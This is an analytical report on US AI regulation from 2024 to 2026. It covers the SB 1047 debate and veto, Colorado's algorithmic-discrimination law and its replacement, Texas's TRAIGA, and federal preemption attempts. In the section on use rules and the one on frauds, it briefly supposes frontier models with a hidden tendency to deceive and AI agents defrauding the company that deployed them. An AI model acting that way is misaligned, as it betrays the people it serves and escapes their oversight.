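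Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a detailed legal critique on August 2. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had offered to support the bill if legislators made a list of changes. An Assembly committee adopted many of them in mid-August, and Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the amended bill was about halfway between the version it had proposed and the original.

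| Before the August amendments | Final text | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Officers certified risks under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs a statement, with no perjury clause | Officers might face prosecution over uncertain predictions |
| Protocols had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Developers take "reasonable care" | Nobody could say what "reasonable assurance" meant |
| A new Frontier Model Division would guide and oversee developers | An existing agency issues non-binding guidance and binding rules for auditors, subject to a board's approval | Detailed official guidance was too rigid for a young science |
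| The state had wider powers to act before harm | Most penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but court orders remain available | Officials might punish companies over disputed methods |
| Fine-tuned models had a compute threshold but no minimum cost | Fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | The bill would cover startups that adapt large models |
| The shutdown duty arguably included copies outside the developer's control | It includes only models and copies the developer controls | Nobody can switch off published weights |

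The perjury clause caused the angriest dispute. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, told founders that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener (2024) correctly replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, not a mistaken forecast. Andreessen Horowitz argued more convincingly that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, making the statements useless. The same incentive would have remained under the final bill, though with less at stake.

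Anthropic concluded that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It expected companies like itself to be able to manage the compliance burden. It liked the requirement to be honest about safety protocols, because nothing at the time stopped a company from misdescribing its own. It still worried that auditors would have to assess compliance with a term as open-ended as "reasonable care", and that the attorney general could seek court orders too freely.

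### Who stood where

No amendment could have satisfied NetChoice and its allies, because they objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They called the harms theoretical and wanted the law to punish wrongdoers directly. Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already prohibits building weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks. This is the argument for relying on misuse law, which has the limits on deterrence and compensation discussed earlier.

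OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on different grounds. It wanted Congress to regulate the development of frontier models, arguing that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the relevant experts. It thought states should regulate harmful uses, such as biased hiring and deepfakes. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company had not criticised a single provision. This was nearly true, since OpenAI objected to California enforcing safety protocols but did not say what was wrong with the protocols.

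Anthropic agreed that the issues SB 1047 addressed might in theory belong at the federal level. But it thought serious misuse might become possible within one to three years, and it doubted that Congress would act in time. That doubt was justified, because the federal government still did not regulate frontier development in May 2026.

Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, objected to the bill's testing duties and its effect on open models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, repeated the point after the August amendments. They also thought that controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons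 would do more good, and that the bill put speculative misuse ahead of scams and nonconsensual pornography, which were already happening. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed the methods behind modern AI, supported the bill. In a *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it required no licence. In a separate article, Bengio (2024) described its compliance requirements as light. Hinton also signed a statement by employees of leading AI companies that called testing for severe harms "feasible and appropriate". Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, and xAI's head of legal among the other signatories.

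Meta and the employees could both be right about testing. Companies were able to test their models and had promised the White House that they would, but experts had not agreed on what counted as a pass. A standard of reasonable care can work without that agreement because it compares a company with its peers, but no company knows in advance exactly how much care is enough.

### Would the bill have covered startups?

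Wiener said flatly that SB 1047 would not apply to startups. The bill did not exempt them, so a young company that spent over $100 million on a single large training run would have had the same duties as Google. Few startups spend that much on one run, however. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that early-stage companies routinely exceed the threshold, citing the many that had raised more than $100 million. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model, which can be far less than a company's total funding.

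The firm also warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. This misread the bill, which applied that figure to the further training of a model that was already covered. The three companies had trained these models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations, which, according to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached.

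The firm was also wrong that everyone who modified a large model would have become subject to the law. The final text required only a "developer", meaning someone who trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds, to write protocols, test and hire auditors. The fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. A startup that spent $1 million adapting someone else's model would have had none of these duties.

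The indirect effect on startups was harder to rule out. The Markup reported that people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times, and many small companies build products on free models like it. If Meta had stopped publishing weights because of the bill, these companies would have been affected even though the bill gave them no legal duties. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and the founder of an AI company, made a similar argument about universities. Li (2024), writing in Fortune, conceded that academic models fell below the threshold but feared that the bill would cover them if public investment grew. The bill would have covered a university's model only if the university spent over $100 million on it.

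### Would open-weight release have become impossible?

Li wrote that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could delete. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he read the latest version, the requirement did not apply once a model had left its developer's control. The final text matched his reading. The shutdown duty covered training runs and models "controlled by a developer", so Meta would not have needed a way to switch off copies on other people's computers.

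The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was still a problem for open developers. They cannot recall published weights, so they would have had to judge the risk once, before release. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open developers even after the amendments, because they cannot track what others do to their code.

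That burden would have been heavier for some models than for others. A developer could have published a model if tests showed that, even without its safeguards, it gave no serious help with weapons or major cyberattacks. If tests showed that the model did give such help, the bill would in practice have prohibited publication. Supporters wanted that result. Opponents who valued open weights for research and competition had reason to object to it, but a ban on publishing dangerous models is much narrower than a ban on open-weight models.

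The text also had a gap that may have been a drafting error. Many of the developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, but included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy whose safeguards someone had removed with a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning was neither a covered model nor a derivative. A court might have closed the gap, since the protocol had to address dangerous modifications of any kind and the original model could still have "materially enabled" any resulting harm, but open developers would not have known until a judge ruled.

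Critics also raised the problem of developers outside California. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted to The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. By his own ranking method, Chinese models already held three of the top six places, so factors other than the bill were also involved. Lofgren and Eshoo noted that a developer in another state could publish a model that Californians would then download. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text did not state this, and the final version did not either. Courts might have read that limit into the bill, but developers who did no business in the state would then have been exempt.

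### Would developers have answered for strangers' misuse?

Li argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable along with the person who misused the model, even though no developer can predict every use. The final text did allow this in some cases, because it covered harms that a model "materially enabled" as well as harms it caused. But the developer would have been liable for its own carelessness, not for the misuse itself.

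If a company found in testing that its model gave substantial help in making a pathogen, released it anyway, and mass deaths followed, the attorney general would have a strong case against it. The case would be weak if the company had tested thoroughly, found no such ability and added good safeguards, but an attacker later defeated them by a method nobody had thought of and mass deaths followed. That company might still reasonably worry that a jury would judge its precautions more harshly after a catastrophe than it would have the day before.

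Wiener overstated how narrow the bill was. In July he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. Under the final text, an imminent threat was enough for penalties, and the state could seek a court order even if no harm had occurred.

He had a stronger case when he said that injured people could already sue developers for negligence. Andreessen Horowitz responded that contracts usually govern software and bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. That protects a developer from a customer who has lost money, but gives little protection against a bystander injured in an attack, who has signed no contract and has suffered more than an economic loss. So for the disasters it was meant to address, SB 1047 would have added a public enforcer and a clearer standard to a liability that already existed in some form.

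### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a law for California alone might be justified if Congress did nothing. He did not adopt the opponents' case for leaving developers alone, but he rejected this particular bill for two main reasons.

One of Newsom's objections was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold after 2026, but the $100 million minimum would still have exempted a cheap model designed for biology. President Biden's order had set a compute threshold a thousand times lower for such models.

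If size is a poor guide to danger, the remedy is to regulate some smaller models as well. A legislature could add separate thresholds for risky fields or require tests of what each model can do. Either approach would bring in smaller developers, including the startups and universities that critics of SB 1047 wanted to protect. Wiener had defended the compute threshold because it spared developers from testing models that were very unlikely to be dangerous. Newsom's objection shows that the threshold would miss some dangerous models, but he did not propose another way to filter them.

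His other reason was that the bill's requirements did not depend on how people used a model. They applied whether or not a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. IBM had made much the same argument to the Senate in 2023. The description was partly fair. A company that trained a covered model and used it only to sort email would still have needed a protocol and an annual audit, but a business that bought access to the model for that purpose would have needed neither.

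This second objection leads to rules on how AI is used, which can reduce errors and discrimination but do little about the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Someone trying to build a biological weapon does not work in a regulated high-risk environment, and may run the model on an ordinary laptop or use it through an ordinary chatbot account. That danger depends on what the model can do and who can get access to it.

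Senator Wiener's office responded that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two objections are compatible if the goal is to regulate dangerous uses regardless of model size. But such a law would cover far more companies than SB 1047, and it would not cover a developer's internal work or the theft of weights before release. A law based only on the first objection would keep the duties on developers but use a better method to select which developers are covered.

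After the veto, Newsom took steps toward regulating both the use of AI and its development. Fortune (2024) reported that he called for a future bill limited to AI in high-risk settings and chose Li, one of SB 1047's best-known opponents, to lead a group of experts on new safeguards. After that group reported, he signed SB 53 in 2025, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the duty of reasonable care.

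## 2024 to 2026: state laws on uses of AI and their retreat

Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model. Four months before his veto, Colorado had enacted a law whose requirements depended almost entirely on how AI was used, and legislators in Texas and Virginia soon proposed similar ones. By May 2026 Colorado had voted to replace its law before anyone had enforced it. Texas had passed a much narrower statute, and Virginia's governor had vetoed his state's bill.

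### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a person got education, a job, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or an essential government service. The act had no compute threshold. It could cover a simple scoring program on a landlord's laptop, but not a frontier model used to write marketing copy.

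The act aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, it covered some unintentional discrimination. For example, an employer's screening software might reject anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and so invite 50 of every 100 men to an interview but only 30 of every 100 women, because more of the women took time off to raise children. Federal employment law can treat such a result as unlawful if the employer cannot justify the rule, and the Colorado act would then have applied too.

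Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A developer had to tell its business customers what kind of data it had used to train the system, how it had tested for bias, and what limitations the system had. If the developer learned that the system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

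A deployer had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about it. The deployer also had to tell people in advance that it was using the system. Anyone it turned down was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

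A company that met these requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to rebut this. Only the attorney general could sue under the act. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and the assessments if they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. They still had to take reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals.

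The bill passed by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Most of its duties were to begin on February 1, 2026.

### Texas and Virginia

In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed HB 1709 in Texas. He said it would let Texans embrace innovation while protecting public trust, privacy and safety, as quoted in Reform Austin's *Texas Moves To Rein In Artificial Intelligence*. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* closely followed Colorado's act, with a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments, but was stricter in some ways. It added duties for distributors, extended the list of consequential decisions to parole, utilities and elections, and required deployers to stop using a system immediately if they had reason to think it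 broke the rules. An opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), said the bill would be the strictest state AI law in the country.

HB 1709 did not pass in the 2025 session. Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which kept the earlier bill's name, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), but dropped the impact assessments and most of the other paperwork. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on June 22, 2025.

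The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. In the screening example, the state would need evidence that the employer meant to keep women out. The act also bans systems intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime, and systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. Government agencies may not give people social scores. Agencies must disclose when they use AI with the public, and health care providers must disclose when they use it with patients.

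The attorney general must give a violator 60 days to fix the problem before suing. Penalties then run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a fixable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an unfixable one. A company is not liable just because someone else used its system in a prohibited way. These provisions make TRAIGA closer to misuse law than to Colorado's use rules. An honest company can comply with little effort, but the act does not do much for people harmed by a system whose bias was unintended.

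Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, another bill modeled on Colorado's, in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24. He argued that it would burden startups and smaller companies in particular, and that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection already covered the harms. Existing law prohibits much of the discrimination that these bills addressed, but the bills would also have required companies to look for it.

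### xAI's lawsuit and the end of Colorado's first law

Colorado officials had doubts about the state's law from the start. CFO Dive reported that Governor Jared Polis was among those who wanted to revisit it because of its possible effects on innovation and competition. Both the technology industry and groups that wanted AI regulated had criticised the law, according to the Miami Herald. In August 2025 Polis signed a bill that postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026, according to a guide by the compliance company GLACIS (2026).

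On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. This was its first intervention in a case about state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department (2026) made two arguments under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The first was that the act required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe this as a claim that the state was forcing developers to discriminate. In the screening example, the employer could raise the share of women it invites by adding points to their scores, which would treat applicants differently because of their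 sex. It could also raise that share without treating anyone differently, by dropping the rule about employment gaps. The act did not tell companies to adjust scores by group, so the argument depends on showing that they would have had no other practical way to comply.

The department also argued that the act permitted discrimination meant to promote diversity. The act excluded from its definition of discrimination any system used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This exclusion was probably the more vulnerable provision, because it made the legality of a practice under the act depend on why it favoured a group. Other civil rights laws still applied, however, so the exclusion did not permit discrimination in general.

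No judge ruled on either argument before the legislature acted. On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to stop enforcement, and the judge approved the agreement within hours, according to Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, instead describes the halt as a temporary restraining order issued on April 27.

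Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 189, on May 1. The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. Legislators had been trying to amend the act for two years, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted, so the lawsuit did not start the retreat, though it may have hurried them. The changes came from a bipartisan committee's report, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

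The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. It applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. Developers must still give deployers documentation. Deployers must give notice that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain its role in plain language.

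A person who is turned down can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, consider the underlying evidence and have the authority to overrule the system. The 2024 act's requirement of human review was looser, and a company could easily have met it with an employee who approved whatever the software recommended.

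The new act also requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer when an automated decision breaks existing discrimination law. The developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither party can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Without this rule, a large software supplier could make a small deployer accept all the liability.

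| | Colorado, 2024 | Texas HB 1709 | TRAIGA | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended bias | Reasonable care to prevent it | Reasonable care to prevent it | Not enough alone to prove a violation | Left to existing discrimination law |
| Impact assessments | At least yearly | At least yearly | None | None |
| Small companies | Conditional exemption from assessments below 50 employees | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
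| Outcome | Replaced before enforcement | Died in 2025 | Signed in 2025 | Due to start January 1, 2027 |

The new law's start date left a six-month gap after June 30, 2026, when the 2024 law's duties were due to begin. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce them that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In May, another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's pending challenge could also delay the new act.

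### A job advertisement on social media

The job advertisement in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example above is from a small business. HB 1709 exempted small businesses, as they note, so the example applies only to a somewhat larger company. On their reading, that company must prepare an impact assessment and a risk management policy because employment is on the list of consequential decisions and people are unlikely to apply if the platform's algorithm never shows them the advertisement.

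HB 1709 as filed treated a system as high-risk only if the decision-maker gave it more weight than any other factor, but the bill did not say which decision counted. A platform's algorithm for targeting job advertisements is probably the main factor in who sees them, but an employer deciding whom to hire does not weigh the platform's choice of audience at all. Whether the algorithm could be high-risk therefore depends on which decision is assessed.

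Two other definitions make the example doubtful. The bill defined "deploy" as putting a system into effect or commercialising it, which describes the platform better than the employer. Its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context, which might have left out job applicants, even though the bill listed employment among its consequential decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading is therefore weaker than they suggest, but the bill was so badly drafted that a cautious lawyer could still have told the company to do the paperwork.

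The example fits Colorado's 2024 act better. In that act, "deploy" meant "use", and the system only had to assist in a decision and be able to change its outcome. A company with 60 employees would have been too big for the small-business exemption. But on the same reading, the company would also have had to notify each person before the algorithm decided whether to show them the advertisement, and it had no way of knowing who those people were. A court would have had good reason to reject that reading, because nobody could have complied with it.

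SB 189 settles the matter by excluding advertising, marketing and search. It also excludes tools used only to draft text for human review, so it does not apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan's other example, an employer who uses a language model to help write the job description. Legislators could therefore fix the overbreadth by drafting more carefully. But because the new act excludes advertising, it does not entitle women to any notice when a platform shows a job mostly to men, even though they lose the chance to apply.

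### Burdens on users and faults that arise in training

More broadly, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect use rules to slow the adoption of AI because these rules apply to many more companies than development rules do. A hospital or retailer would have to answer technical questions that AI researchers themselves struggle with. Some companies would decide not to use AI at all, and others would leave every decision about it to senior managers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people experiment with it. They also worry that a rule about the proper way to use AI will write today's business practices into law.

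This is plausible, but Colorado never enforced the duties, so its experience cannot confirm it. The objection is also much weaker for some uses than others. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments could be "reasonable and prudent" when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims. They object mainly to rules that treat millions of harmless uses the same way.

They also argue that use rules miss some of the most serious risks of frontier models, such as a hidden tendency to deceive, which only a developer is in a position to notice. The first people harmed may be the model's own users. If a company gave an AI agent control of its purchasing and the agent defrauded it, a rule requiring the company to assess the agent for racial bias would not have helped. Colorado's duties on developers would not have helped either, because they too concerned only discrimination.

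That is a strong argument against relying on use rules alone, but not against having any. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that some use rules are justified, although they prefer entity-based regulation for frontier AI.

### Ten thousand frauds a day

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) writes that prosecution should remain the main way to deal with crimes people commit with AI. He accepts advance paperwork for ordinary companies in some areas but says it often doesn't settle the hard question of what responsible use looks like. He would prefer regulators to set measurable standards for each industry.

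He then argues that prosecution cannot do the job alone. He imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each case, while the developer might have no duty to change the model that made the frauds possible. If an investigator could complete 50 cases a year, one day of fraud would take 200 investigators a year:

10,000 cases ÷ 50 cases per investigator per year = 200 investigator-years

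If the developer could block 90 percent of the attempts, it would prevent 9,000 of those cases. Ball also thinks it is unjust for taxpayers to pay the whole cost of harms that a company's product makes possible.

The example probably overstates how much work the police would have, since one gang might be behind thousands of the frauds and a single prosecution could stop it. The developer also can't block criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers. But when they rent a model from its developer, the developer can see patterns across accounts that no single victim or police force can. Requiring developers to look for those patterns would prevent harm that prosecutors could punish only after it happened.

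### The case for rules at the point of use

Those who defend use rules focus on a different kind of harm. A person who loses a flat or a job because of faulty software is harmed now, whether or not any model ever helps someone build a weapon. Colorado's law was meant to protect people from biased decisions about them, according to KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (2026). Fortune (2025) called the risks in California's SB 1047 more theoretical than the discrimination that HB 1709 addressed.

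Discrimination also often arises from how a company uses a system. In the screening example, the bias came from the employer's rule about gaps and from the applicants' work histories, so testing the underlying model before release would not have revealed it. The software might also have been trained with far too little computation to fall under any law with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Rules on frontier development therefore cannot replace rules on use. Rules on use have a similar limit, because enforcing them would not detect deception a model learned in training.

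Relying on existing discrimination law, as Youngkin proposed, leaves a problem of evidence. A woman rejected by the software knows only her own result, not that it invited 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Only the employer, or perhaps its software supplier, has those figures. The 2024 act required the employer to check for discrimination every year. SB 189 gives the woman an explanation and a chance of human review, which may correct a mistake in her case, but it doesn't require anyone to compare the results for men and women. The attorney general could investigate, but the legislature set aside only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time job.

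## 2025 to early 2026: the federal turn against AI rules and the fight over state laws

While Colorado and Texas were cutting back their rules on uses of AI, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws. They had little federal regulation to repeal, because Congress had passed no licensing law and President Biden's executive order mainly required reports. Most binding rules, enacted or proposed, came from the states.

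### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending developers' duty to report large training runs and the results of their red-team tests. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to review their actions under the old order and called for a new plan.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned an international AI summit in Paris that heavy restrictions could end up "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". No American rule had come close to doing that, so the warning applied more to possible future rules and to the European Union, whose technology rules he also criticised.

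In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a break with regulation in the name of safety, but CAISI was still responsible for testing models for abilities relevant to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, kept these tests. It called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also called for federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, a measure both sides of the 2023 debate had supported. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing and quoted its statement that the most powerful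 systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Supporters of licensing had started from much the same premise. But Biden had compelled developers to hand over test results, whereas Trump's plan depended on their cooperation, which they could legally refuse.

The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* points out that the guide did not specifically mention misinformation. The plan also urged agencies not to direct federal money "toward states with burdensome AI regulations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025). This revived a weaker form of an idea the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier.

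### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. The text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included any statistical or data-based process whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision, a definition that would cover many credit-scoring formulas that predate ChatGPT.

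The bill made two main exceptions. States could still enforce a provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce laws that made AI easier to adopt, provided those laws placed no special requirements on it. The bill mentioned generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any comparable system, only in the second exception. Read literally, that exception covered a general consumer protection law only if the law's main purpose was to help AI spread. A state could have argued that such a law did not regulate AI at all, but it would have had to persuade a judge.

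The moratorium departed from the principle of regulating uses instead of development. It would have blocked Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, which regulates use, as well as SB 1047, had Newsom signed it. Only criminal law would clearly have survived, so a state that wanted to keep a rule on AI hiring software would have had an incentive to make violations a crime.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, wrote on June 3 that she would have voted no if she had known about the AI provision, as Tuquero (2025) reported for PolitiFact.

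Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has nothing to do with the budget, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban to tie it to federal funding. Under his first version, states that regulated AI could not receive grants from a $42 billion broadband programme. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a later version applied the condition only to a new $500 million AI fund.

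Senators disagreed about what this version meant. Cruz said that only states that accepted money from the new $500 million fund would have to comply (Neenan, 2025, *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording would let the Commerce Department take back broadband money it had already committed. The broadband programme was about 85 times as large as the new fund, so if Cantwell was right, few states could have afforded to refuse to comply.

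On June 29 Cruz agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban. The ban would last five years, and states could keep general laws on matters such as child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cantwell objected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that companies would use this phrase to fight every suit over addictive social media. She also thought the deal would end state laws on robocalls, some decades old, because they treat automatic diallers differently from human callers and so are not general laws. Her first objection was stronger, because social networks run on automated recommendations and nobody knew how courts would measure an undue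 burden.

Blackburn withdrew her support the next evening. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own text, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had little reason to vote for a losing provision, and Cruz said the compromise would have passed "easily" if Blackburn had stayed. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the ban, also warned that the vote did not mean that nearly every senator opposed preempting state AI laws. It attributed the result to the way Republicans had written the ban to fit the budget rules.

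Another weakness of the ban was that it set no federal rule to replace the state laws it would have blocked. When Congress has overridden state law in the past, it has usually put a federal rule in its place, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that September. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress cannot just forbid states to legislate and must regulate private conduct. Making the ban a condition of a grant might have avoided that constitutional problem.

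### The order of December 2025

Republicans tried again in the annual defence bill late in 2025, and failed again. On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the text of which is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the order told federal agencies to put pressure on the states with powers they already had:

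- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states on it.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state ones.

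The order named only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act, and said it might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. The order gave no example of this happening, and the act had not yet taken effect.

The order also exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI from the legislation that White House advisers were to draft for Congress. The exemption did not apply to the task force, so the order did not prevent it from suing over a child safety law.

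The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that of the agencies with tasks due by March 11, only the Justice Department met the deadline, when it created the task force on January 9. The communications commission did not have to begin until after the Commerce Department had published its list, so Commerce's delay held up the commission's work. The task force also faced a difficult precedent for one of its main arguments, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states.

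### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its draft for Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The four-page framework had no legal force. It recommended that Congress protect children, strengthen enforcement against AI scams and make sure security agencies understand frontier models, but it advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

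The framework would bar states from three things:

- regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security
- unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI
- penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models"

States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, including against AI developers, and would keep control over zoning and their own use of AI.

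The second prohibition matters as much as the first because it restricts rules on how AI is used. An employer may lawfully choose between job applicants without writing an impact assessment. A state law that requires an assessment only when AI helps with the choice therefore burdens a lawful activity because AI is used, and the remaining question is whether the burden is "undue". CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* raises the question of whether the clause would cover AI decisions in employment and health care, which the framework does not settle.

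| | House moratorium, May 2025 | Compromise, June 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 5 years | No end date |
| State rules on AI development | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| State rules specific to AI use | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Blocked if they unduly burden lawful activity |
| General state laws | Protection unclear | Kept if not an undue burden on AI | Kept, but with no penalties on developers for crimes by others |
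| Federal rules on frontier development | None | None | None |

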